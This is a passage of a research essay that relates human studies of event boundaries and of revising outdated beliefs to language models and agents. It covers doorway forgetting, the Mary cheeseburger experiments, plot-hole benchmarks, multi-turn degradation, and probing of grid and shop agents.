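After walking through a doorway, people wrongly rejected real objects 19% of the time, compared with 12% when they stayed in the room, and wrongly accepted false combinations 22% of the time, compared with 7%. The effect also appeared in real rooms. Returning to the original room did not improve memory, so the effect isn't just that people remember things best where they learned them. Radvansky and colleagues suggest that an object carried through a door belongs to two events, and that the two memories compete.

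McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021), in *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, found much less evidence of the effect in four experiments. They used virtual rooms that all looked the same, and participants couldn't tell in advance whether they would pass through a door. In the first experiment, doorways made no reliable difference, but people recognised about 95% of the real objects either way, so there was little room to detect a decline. In the second, people also had to count backwards. Doorways still had no reliable effect on recognition of real objects, but they raised false acceptances from 30% to 38%. In the other two experiments, people memorised an arrangement of 16 butterfly photographs, then walked along a hallway or watched a video of the walk. Curtains across the hallway changed their accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

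The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, doorways had their largest effect on false combinations, such as accepting "red cone" after handling a red cube and a blue cone. Someone who makes this mistake remembers the colours and shapes but not which belong together. An agent would make a similar mistake if it remembered two files and two folders but confused which file was in which folder. The failed replications suggest that a boundary alone may not be enough to cause this confusion, and that it also takes a noticeable change of surroundings or a heavy load on memory.

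### Boundaries that models mark and boundaries they show

Language models can divide a story into events when someone asks them to. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, told GPT-3, now long out of date, to copy a story and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared the result with the consensus of people who had pressed a key at each boundary while listening to the same story. Their measure was the Hamming distance:

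d = gaps between sentences where the two disagree / all gaps between sentences

Michelmann and colleagues had 205 people divide a seven-minute story into events. GPT-3's distance from the consensus of the first listening was 0.255, and it averaged 0.261 over repeated runs, compared with 0.281 for individual listeners. They conclude that GPT-3 was closer to the consensus than a typical person.

That comparison is much weaker than it sounds. The published distances imply that the story had 94 gaps, and that 9 of the 23 boundaries GPT-3 marked were among the 19 in the consensus. Placing 23 boundaries at random would match between four and five on average, so GPT-3 did better than chance, as the researchers' statistical test also shows. But someone who marked no boundaries would disagree with the consensus at only 19 of the 94 gaps, a distance of 0.20, which is closer to the consensus than either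 GPT-3 or the average listener. The measure favors marking fewer boundaries, which probably explains much of the improvement when the researchers asked for "long" events and GPT-3 marked fewer.

They also compared the probability GPT-3 gave to a new line with the share of people who pressed the key at that moment. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.37 for this story, but only about 0.1 for a longer one. GPT-3 also had an advantage over people listening for the first time, because its input included the text after each possible boundary.

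Even perfect agreement would not show that GPT-3 processes stories as a series of events. A model can use paragraph breaks and chapter endings to learn where people like to divide a story. But its activations might not change in any special way at those points when it reads the story for another purpose.

He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) examined activations directly in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, though at the ends of sentences rather than events. They ran stories through Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At the last word of a sentence, the activations varied in more independent directions than elsewhere, and their path from word to word became straighter. The change from one word to the next was largest just after the boundary. They then tested whether other properties of the words, such as how poorly a word fitted the preceding ones, explained these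 effects. With those properties accounted for, knowing that a word ended a sentence still helped considerably to predict the shape of the activations, but hardly helped to predict surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is.

So a boundary can have a clear effect on a model's activations and little effect on its output probabilities. But the study covers only one model and can't separate the effect of a sentence ending from the effects of what comes with it, such as punctuation. Most sentences also don't end an event. A more direct test would ask the model about a fact from a fixed number of words earlier, and compare its accuracy after sentence endings where people perceive an event boundary with its accuracy after endings where they don't. A transformer can still access earlier activations after any boundary within its context, so lower accuracy after event boundaries would mean that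 the model had learned to attend to those activations less or had confused them with something else.

The dispute over error and uncertainty also matters for anyone who wants to divide a model's context automatically. Surprisal depends on which word arrives, whereas the model's uncertainty beforehand is the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and so is the surprisal of each word. If the model gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the unlikely word has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. In an agent's record, a random identifier has high surprisal although nothing has ended. A message that all tests have passed may be expected, yet it marks the end of a stage of the work and leaves many possible next steps. Dividing the record wherever surprisal is high would tend to put a boundary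 at the identifier and miss the end of the stage.

### Cuts imposed on an agent

The nearest thing to an event boundary in many long agent runs comes from the harness, when it replaces much of a long record with a summary or passes the task to another model with a written description of the work so far. In the notation used earlier, the new record is roughly

r′ = task ⊕ summary of r ⊕ recent steps

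The model then sees only r′. The command that moved the settings file would have renamed it instead if the folder `config` had not existed. If the summary records only that the agent tidied the settings either way, and the rest of r′ is also the same, the model will give each possible next action the same probability in both cases. It can find out which happened only by looking at the project again, because further reasoning can't recover the difference.

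Summaries are especially likely to omit facts that no observation stated, such as the file's new path, because the model has no sentence about them to copy. It has to work them out when it writes the summary. This is difficult for a model that reconstructs facts only when asked, because nobody has asked about the file yet. A careful model can go through the files one by one and work out the state of each, but it still has to guess which details will matter.

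SWE-agent got better results with shortened observations, which suggests that a shorter record is not always worse. Removing old mentions of a file's path could help because they may compete with the new path, much as a person's two memories of a carried object may compete. But SWE-agent kept the old commands, so an agent with that kind of record could still infer the new path from the command that moved the file, whereas a summary can leave out the move.

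The cuts a harness makes differ from human event boundaries in several ways. A harness often cuts because the record has reached a certain length, which can happen between moving a file and correcting the references to it. In people, the change is tied to the activity and takes time. In the brain-imaging study, patterns of activity began to shift about 12 seconds before a boundary and were most stable about 12 seconds after it. People also keep long-term memories of what came before. Radvansky's participants recognised 81% of the real objects even after passing through a doorway, whereas a detail that a harness deletes is gone from the model's input.

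According to event segmentation theory, people at an event boundary build their new event model largely from what they perceive at that moment. After a summary, an agent instead starts with a text about the past, which may describe a state that the agent inferred but never checked. The agent gets current information only if it or the harness then inspects the environment.

A handoff at the end of a subtask resembles a human boundary more closely. *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* (Nguyen, 2024) attributes to Kuperberg the view that people perceive a boundary when they believe the actor's goal has changed. A new subtask usually brings a new goal, and many details of the old subtask no longer matter. But the receiving model never saw the earlier work. If the description gives the settings file's old path, the model has no record of the file being moved that would reveal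 the mistake.

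## Noticing contradictions and revising outdated beliefs

An agent that starts from a wrong description of its project may still discover the mistake when a file turns out to be missing or a command fails. To recover, it has to notice that the new information conflicts with the old and stop relying on the old. Psychologists have studied both abilities in readers since the early 1990s, often using a story about a woman called Mary.

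### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien published the best-known experiment in 1993. Steiner's 2011 thesis, *Individual differences in updating information during reading*, which O'Brien directed, reprints the story. Mary arrives early at a restaurant to meet a friend. In one version she loves junk food and eats at McDonald's at least three times a week. In another she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and refuses anything fried. Over the next six sentences, the friend arrives, they chat, and they look at the menu. Every version then has the same target sentence: "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries."

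People read this sentence more slowly if the text earlier described Mary as a vegetarian. The sentence fits the ones just before it, so it can only conflict with that description, several sentences back. Readers can hold very little text in working memory, so they must have retrieved the description when they read about the order, even though nobody had asked them about Mary's diet.

The slowdown in experiments like this is modest. In *Impact of Respectfulness on Semantic Integration During Discourse Processing*, a 2025 study with different materials, people took an average of 880 milliseconds to read sentences that didn't fit the preceding text and 789 milliseconds to read ones that did, a difference of about 12%.

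Whole-sentence reading times don't show whether readers notice a conflict at the conflicting words or only at the end of the sentence. In *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies*, Stewart, Kidd and Haigh (2009) had 30 people read 16 stories one word at a time. In one story, a singer starts a song at either the side or the centre of the stage, and later moves "to the centre of the stage". Readers slowed down at those words if she had started at the centre. A second experiment found the same for conflicts with a character's traits. An earlier study by other researchers had found a reliable delay only after the conflict, but it timed whole lines of text, which may have hidden a small effect.

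The result for Carly is surprising because readers rarely track locations without a reason. But a reader could leave the location in long-term memory and retrieve it only when a later sentence mentions the stage. O'Brien and Jerome Myers proposed a similar mechanism in their memory-based view, in which each new sentence automatically reactivates anything in memory that shares enough features with it, relevant or not. In the opposing explanation-based view, readers actively search for meaning and update their situation model as they read.

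The memory-based view loosely resembles attention in a transformer, which also matches the current word against everything earlier in the text. Both could retrieve old information after it has stopped being true.

### Facts that no longer hold

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 1998 by adding a version in which Mary is not a vegetarian. Mary remembers a recent party at which the friend, as a joke, told everyone that Mary had been a strict vegetarian for ten years. The cheeseburger is therefore in character, and readers who had updated their picture of Mary should read the target sentence as fast as those who knew that Mary loved junk food. Readers of this version were faster than those who believed that Mary was a vegetarian, but still reliably slower than the junk-food group.

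A joke leaves some doubt about what Mary really eats, so in 2010 O'Brien, Cook and Guéraud used an irreversible change. In their story, which Steiner also reprints, a couple decides not to cut down an old oak, but lightning strikes it and it has to come down. Readers still read the sentence saying that only a stump remained more slowly than readers of a version in which the couple had the tree cut down.

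Zwaan and Madden disputed in 2004 that outdated facts linger like this. They argued that the 1998 stories had confounds, and when they removed these, their results favoured the view that only the current situation affects reading. Studies that support lingering also show that readers can overcome it. When Guéraud, Harmon and Peracchi gave readers as many sentences about a character's new trait as about the old one, the slowdown disappeared. In other experiments, one sentence was enough if it explained why the earlier impression was wrong. For example, if a man trips over his partner's feet all evening, it helps to learn that someone had just waxed the floor, but not just that his balance is usually excellent. Steiner found that skilled readers used such explanations, while outdated information continued to disrupt less skilled readers.

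Corrections can also fail after reading is over. Richter and Singer (2017) include corrected news reports among the texts that require readers to revise what they have already stored. In a 1994 study by Johnson and Seifert, people read a report on a fire in a room that had probably contained oil paint and gas cylinders. Some of them later read that the room had been empty, but they still tended to mention the paint and cylinders as a possible cause.

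Readers also miss some conflicts altogether. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. In a 1991 experiment by Reder and Kusbit, people gave this kind of answer to 24–29% of such questions, even though the researchers had told them to watch for errors. People often settle for an interpretation good enough for the moment. An average slowdown across many readers and stories therefore doesn't mean every reader noticed every contradiction, or could have said what was wrong.

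### The same stories in language models

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, gave stories of this type to six open models. They took 18 pairs from an earlier study of readers and wrote seven more with the help of Claude. The two stories in a pair differ only in a passage near the beginning, which the target sentence contradicts in one version and not in the other.

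They first measured the perplexity of the target sentence, which is another way of expressing surprisal:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token, in bits)

All six models gave the sentence a higher perplexity when it contradicted the story. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 in conflicts like Mary's, an increase of about 0.9 bits per token.

The researchers then fitted linear probes to distinguish coherent from incoherent stories, once at the last token of the target sentence and once at the last token of the story. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Both versions of a story were always in the same part of the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a story from training. The researchers also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

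| | Probe at the conflict | Probe at the story's end | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

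The probes performed well at the point of conflict but much worse a few sentences later. In most models, the ratings barely differed between the two versions. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a gap the paper reports as 1.66 points, although the averages it lists differ by 1.86. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent didn't help.

de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may lose the information before they have to give a rating. They point out that the model with the best ratings also had the best probe results at the end of the story. But Qwen2.5 72B had the same result there and separated the versions by only 0.7 points. The information may also stay where the conflict occurred, where later tokens can still attend to it, much as the containers' contents did in the experiments of Prakash and colleagues. In that case, a weak probe at the end would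 say little about what the model could retrieve.

A more basic problem, which de Langis and colleagues raise, is that the probes may detect unexpectedness rather than incoherence, since all the incoherent events were also unexpected. The target sentence has the same words in both versions, so the probe must be picking up some effect of the earlier text, but that effect could just be surprise. Telling the two apart would take stories with an event that is unlikely but contradicts nothing, such as a stranger paying for Mary's lunch. The party joke from 1998 would be another good test, because it mentions vegetarianism at length but makes the cheeseburger coherent.

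The ratings' low sensitivity is also partly due to how the researchers asked for them. One of their three instructions told the model to rate the story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence. A story with one odd sentence is still mostly coherent, so a 6 isn't absurd, and the paper has no human ratings for comparison. *Validation of illustrated texts* used a fairer method, in which participants judged after every sentence whether it was consistent with everything before it. Models could do the same, and their answers would be easier to compare with the probe's results at the point of conflict.

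The results for the two reasoning models are also mixed. R1-Distill-Llama separated the versions no better than the ordinary Llama of the same size. Qwen3 8B separated them by over a point, compared with almost nothing for Qwen2.5 7B, though these models differ in more than reasoning. Reasoning also produced false alarms. For example, Qwen3 flagged a character exercising both before and after a walk as a possible inconsistency.

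### Conflicts with a setting and with a character

The stories contain two kinds of conflict. In ten of the pairs, an event violates what people expect of a setting, as when a man dresses in old jeans for a formal restaurant. In the other fifteen, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. Once a model knows the setting, it can recognize from general knowledge that the jeans are odd. To notice the conflict in Mary's story, it has to use the story's detail that she avoids meat.

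de Langis and colleagues report larger perplexity differences and better probe accuracy for conflicts with a setting, and conclude that models may rely more on world knowledge than on the particular story. The perplexity result is weaker than it looks. The target sentences in the setting stories had a much higher perplexity to begin with, and the same proportional increase then gives a larger difference. In the 18 original pairs, a conflict multiplied average perplexity by about 1.9 in the setting stories and 1.8 in the trait stories, averaged over the six models. On that measure, there is hardly any asymmetry to explain.

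The human comparison has a similar weakness. People took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the target sentences in setting stories and 1,914 in trait stories, which is not a reliable difference. But these averages combine coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't show how much a conflict slowed people down in each type of story. The researchers had too little data to test that.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that models fall back on typical cases in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*. They tested seven models on stories that said either that Lena "ran" down the stairs or that she "was running" down them. After "ran", models and people both recognised 88% of the time that a statement such as "Lena downstairs" was true. After "was running", people accepted 71% of the time that Lena was not yet downstairs, but the models did so only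 18% of the time. The models usually treated an action in progress as finished. An agent that read a log in the same way would assume that a program still being installed was already installed.

Most of what an agent has to track is specific to its task, like Mary's diet. An agent can guess where a settings file usually is from general knowledge of software, but it can only learn from the record that this one has moved.

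### Looking for plot holes

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested whether models can find a contradiction anywhere in a story, whereas the researchers who used the Mary stories knew which sentence to examine. Their benchmark, FlawedFictions, uses short published stories such as fairy tales and myths. To create a plot hole, they had a language model divide a story into three acts, pick a fact from the first act, and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third. For example, the first act might give a character one nationality while the later acts depend on a different one. Human annotators accepted about 70% of the results, leaving 207 flawed stories, which were mixed with 207 originals.

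The model must decide whether a story contains an error and, if so, identify the conflicting sentences. Accuracy counts only the yes-or-no answer, while a stricter score also requires the model to locate the error if there is one. For a story without an error, answering "no error" earns full credit on both scores. Always giving that answer scores about 50% on both. The second pair of columns is for a separate set of 200 longer stories.

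| | Accuracy, short | Strict score, short | Accuracy, long | Strict score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Students of English | 76% | 68% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 55% | 52% | 53% | 46% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |

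All of these models are at least a year and a half old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but the pattern of errors is more informative. The long stories average only 2,703 words, far below the models' input limits, yet no model did much better on them than the program that never finds an error. One reason may be that longer stories have many more pairs of sentences that could contradict each other. A story with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 sentences give 780 pairs and 160 give 12,720. But the long stories also differed from the short ones in that they were all fairy tales and one researcher checked most of them alone.

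More reasoning mostly didn't help, and sometimes it made results worse. The 7% score for o3-mini implies that it reported plot holes in at least 85% of the sound long stories, since it would have received full credit for each sound story it judged to have none. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settle on a wrong suspicion and keep building on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, as its strict score on the short stories rose from 55% to 66% when it could reason first.

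The students' mistakes were mostly overlooked details, while the models tended to see contradictions where there were none. For example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency or miscounted the characters who were still alive. An agent with this weakness might revise a belief that was already correct.

Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector to look for plot holes in models' summaries of fairy tales. It flagged 31% of the original tales, many of them presumably by mistake, and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate of any model they tried. In one original, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. When a harness summarizes an agent's record, it can likewise leave out an event that later events depend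 on.

### Early answers that models do not take back

A model in a conversation may also have to revise something it said itself. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a second language model play the user, revealing at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user starts by asking how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages say that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. At this point, a model might answer 60 / 20 = 3 hours. Then the user mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour. Jay therefore gains only 12 snowballs an hour, and the answer becomes 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

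The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, covering 600 instructions in six types of task, from arithmetic to writing database queries. On average, models performed 39% worse when they got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. Splitting the instructions hardly changed their content, since models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in one message. The drop was especially large in a task that required calls to software tools, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95% to 33% and GPT-4.1 from 95% to 63%.

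To see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times and compared good runs with bad ones:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by only 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. A model could usually still do the task on a good run, but its scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction now differed by about 50 points. Two models tested in more detail became unreliable even when the instruction came in just two parts.

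Laban and colleagues attribute this to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relying on their own earlier answers. The best evidence comes from conversations in which the user repeated all the information in one last message. GPT-4o scored 77% with this reminder, 59% without it, and 91% when it got the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. Because the last message was complete, something in the earlier conversation must account for the gap between 77% and 91%. The model's own wrong answers are the most likely cause, and Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more errors after seeing their own errors supports this. In Laban and colleagues' study, the scores of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell as much as those of the other models.

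The test is somewhat unfair to the models because they weren't told that more information was coming, and a person asked how long Jay will need might also guess. But each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model that guessed early got several attempts.

Newer papers disagree about the cause of the drop but agree that it is real. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misjudge what the user wants rather than lack the ability, and report that a method based on this diagnosis significantly reduces the drop. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even frontier models still have the problem. They trained small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to an instruction given gradually over a conversation as they would to the complete instruction.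 This brought the models to 92% to 100% of their performance on complete instructions. Because each model's only teacher was itself, it must already have had the ability, and training changed how it used the conversation.

### When an agent gets an unexpected result

Suppose the project in the earlier example had no folder named `config`, so the agent's command renamed the settings file instead of moving it. When the agent later tries to open `config/settings.yaml`, the shell reports that `config` is not a directory. This conflict is much easier to notice than the one involving Mary's cheeseburger, because it appears in an error message. An agent could notice it without being able to detect subtle contradictions, so poor results on plot holes do not mean that it would miss the error.

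Interpreting the message is harder. The agent may conclude that the settings file is missing and write a new one, or it may trace the problem to its own command at step 4. The reading experiments don't test this, because readers can continue without working out why Mary ordered a cheeseburger. The conversation experiments come closer to testing it. An agent that decides early that a bug is in a particular file has made the same kind of commitment as a model that answers "3 hours", and its explanation stays in the record while it reads the next test results.

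But the 39% drop doesn't apply to agents. It comes from conversations in which users left out parts of the task. Agents often have complete instructions from the start, and the same models did well when they had those. The models in those conversations also couldn't check their assumptions, whereas an agent can, for example by listing the files in a folder.

The closest parallel to Mary's order is a result that conflicts with the record but produces no error message. For example, a test run may pass but include fewer tests than before, or a listing may show a file that the agent believes it deleted. Nobody asks the agent about such conflicts, and it can easily carry on. The Mary experiments suggest that the agent's activations might reflect the conflict without affecting what it does next. However, those experiments used small or old models and may have measured only surprise. Agents sometimes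 carry on even after an explicit failure, as Google's agent did when it couldn't create a folder.

The 1998 design would also work well for agents. A researcher could write two records that both end with the settings file in `config`. In one, the file has always been there, and in the other, the agent moved it from `app`. The two records should mention each folder equally often. If the model gives the old path a higher probability in the record with the move, the outdated location still influences it, as Mary's supposed vegetarianism influenced readers. The researcher could then add a sentence explaining why the file had to move, to test whether the explanation helps a model as much as it helps a reader.

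## What agents represent about their surroundings while they act

In most experiments so far, a model tracked changes described in a text. An agent causes the changes itself, and it has to choose its next action as well as keep track of its surroundings. Researchers have studied this mainly in small grids, where an agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal. The software gives researchers the true state and the best moves at every step, so they can compare the true state with the one a probe decodes from the activations, and the best moves with the one the agent makes.

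### A grid in full view

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on grids 7 to 15 cells wide. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and the model reasoned briefly before answering with a direction. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

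The researchers trained a probe to identify what was in a cell from the cell's coordinates and the activations at the end of the prompt. Applying the probe to every cell gives a decoded map. A probe made from a small nonlinear network labelled about 70% of cells correctly. On grids 11 cells wide, it labelled 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Depending on grid size, the nonlinear probe correctly labelled the goal's cell 83% to 99% of the time and the agent's cell 72% to 100%. It also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal or the agent, which blurred the map. When it had to pick a single cell, it was off by less than two steps on average.

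Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the linear probe's design may explain much of it. Its score for each type of cell c has the form

score(c) = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

where h stands for the activations and x and y are the cell's coordinates. The activations can only raise or lower a score by the same amount over the whole grid. A probe like this can't mark scattered walls, however simply the model encodes them.

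On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves would have been best moves if the decoded map were correct. Slightly more, 87%, were best moves on the real grid, perhaps because the model can attend to the grid in the prompt for details. Of the moves that were poor on the real grid, 58% would have been good on the decoded map, which suggests that some mistakes came from an imprecise map. But two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a poor move can fit a wrong map by chance.

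The researchers also transplanted activations between grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Transplanting them at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but transplanting them at all layers always changed it. The all-layer result is weak evidence that the model uses an internal map, because replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid.

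### Why the map fades after reasoning

The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in the same model on a single grid with a key and a locked door. Before reasoning, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. Afterwards, their accuracy was 89.5% for the key and 88.6% for the door. The probe for the agent's location was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

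This doesn't mean that the model lost the information about the grid, because the grid was still in the prompt and the probes read different tokens in the two cases. By the end of its reasoning, the model had usually settled on a move, so the last tokens no longer needed to encode a map. When Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at different points and forced an answer, the preferred move had typically stopped changing about halfway through. Arghal and colleagues' probes also read the next move more accurately after reasoning (66%) than before it (42%).

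Okcu and colleagues then measured how far the agent's choices departed from what its decoded beliefs would recommend. They estimated how much the agent valued each state from its past choices, then calculated

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

using the probabilities that the probes gave to each state. The gap shrank from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning, although the decoded beliefs had become less certain. That fits the idea that reasoning helps to turn information into a choice. However, the estimated values were a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. They predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after it, when guessing would give 25%, so the size of the gap means little.

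They also describe three cases in which the model chose a blocked direction but, when asked separately, correctly reported that it was blocked. The model may have worked this out only because it was asked.

### When the agent has to remember

In both studies, the prompt contained the full current grid, so the agent never had to remember what its own actions had changed. The studies therefore show how the model encodes a scene rather than how it keeps track of the effects of its past actions.

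Arghal and colleagues also tested agents on grids whose cells stayed hidden until the agent came near them. Although the model had its full history, and in some runs its earlier reasoning too, it retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. The models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the current position and rarely mentioned past moves. The researchers reported these tests informally and did not probe the activations, so it isn't clear whether the models lacked the information or didn't use it.

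An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, probed small models from 2024 that had to work out a position, without reasoning, from a starting point and a list of movement commands. The best linear probes of the instruction-tuned models explained only 35% to 46% of the variation in the final coordinates. The probes' accuracy also didn't predict how well the models answered. Probes recovered the position about equally well from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but with English commands Qwen answered 62% of the questions correctly and Llama only 2%. Llama's score is far below chance for a multiple-choice test, which suggests that it had trouble with the answer format.

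*Theory of Space* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents that explored a space and had to report their beliefs about its layout. The agents' spatial knowledge deteriorated over time. When the layout changed, they often failed to replace their earlier beliefs, especially if they worked from images.

### A partly hidden grid and a simulated shop

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of failure, in which an agent has the information it needs and still chooses badly. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In the first, the agent had 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid and could see only the four cells next to it. In the second, WebShop, it searched a simulated shop for a product that matched an instruction and received a reward between 0 and 1 for what it bought.

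The agents did poorly and often went back and forth between the same two actions. In the grid, Qwen-7B reached the goal in 13% of episodes and got into such a loop in 81%. GPT-OSS succeeded in 55% and looped in 33%, and Qwen-32B succeeded in 58% and looped in 42%. In the shop, Qwen-7B did best, with an average reward of 0.51. Qwen-32B averaged 0.29 and GPT-OSS 0.25, and both often ran out of steps without buying anything.

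The grid agents seemed to have a map of their surroundings. Linear probes with a separate output for each cell identified whether it was free, blocked or still unknown with 96% accuracy for GPT-OSS and 98% for Qwen-32B. They got all 25 cells right in 72% to 80% of cases. Guessing the most common label for each position was right for about 61% of cells and never produced a fully correct map.

But an appendix shows that the prompt listed every known free cell and every known obstacle at each step. The software kept this record for the agent, so the probes show only that the model could read it. In this respect, the hidden grid is more like Arghal and colleagues' visible grids than their grids with fog.

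Luo and colleagues then asked whether the activations also show how good each action is. In the grid, they defined the value of an action a in state s as

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where sₐ is the cell the action leads to, g is the goal, and d is the shortest distance between them if every unknown cell is free. In the shop, they let the agent continue 40 times from each product it might click on and averaged the final rewards. They trained linear probes to rank the actions by value, then compared the probe's top choice with the agent's.

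| | Both right | Only the choice right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34% to 58% of states, while the reverse hardly ever happened. The shop shows a similar pattern with a less accurate probe. However, the shop figures cover only decisions in which the model, when sampled repeatedly, clicked on at least two different products, so they probably overstate how often it goes wrong in the shop as a whole.

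Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents represented the values of their actions but did not reliably use them. The distinction between representing a state and using it also applies to the consequences of actions.

### Whether the model has the values a probe finds

The conclusion depends on whether the model computed those values or the probe did. In the grid, a linear probe needs very little to rank the actions. Suppose the activations encode only the agent's position (x, y) and the goal's position (gₓ, gᵧ). The probe could score the four moves like this:

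- right: gₓ − x
- left: x − gₓ
- up: gᵧ − y
- down: y − gᵧ

The move with the highest score always brings the agent closer to the goal. For example, if the agent is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (1, 4), "up" gets 3, "down" gets −3, and "left" and "right" get 0. These scores are linear in the positions, so the probe can compute them even if the model never compared any moves.

Luo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They tested the probes on new maps, so the probes could not have memorised the layouts. They also compared the probes with a rule that uses only the straight distance to the goal, counted in steps. This rule fails when a known obstacle forces a detour, but the probes still ranked the actions correctly in such cases, so they must have used information about obstacles.

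That still doesn't show that the model had planned a route. The prompt lists at every step which of the four neighbouring cells are blocked, and a linear probe can subtract a large penalty for a blocked neighbour. In the example above, if (1, 2) is blocked, "left" and "right" would then score highest, and both are correct first steps of a detour. In another test, probes predicted the distance to the goal from every cell, and again beat the simple rule where detours were necessary. But the simple rule always underestimates the distance in those cases, so a probe could beat it by adding some distance for each nearby obstacle.

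A better control is to train the same kind of probe directly on the facts in the prompt. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the model may have done nothing beyond reading the prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses this control in games with hidden information. In one, the agent plays repeatedly against an opponent and has to infer the opponent's strategy from past moves. The control did nearly as well as the activation probe at predicting this strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves. For two harder quantities, the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, the control stayed near chance while the activation probe did much better, so the model must have transformed the information in some useful way.

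As in the earlier probing studies, training a probe on random labels would show how much the probe can fit by itself, and probing an untrained network would show how much of the result comes from the architecture alone. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses similar controls, comparing its probes with others trained on shuffled and random beliefs. It also tests whether the model encodes only its predictions for the next token.

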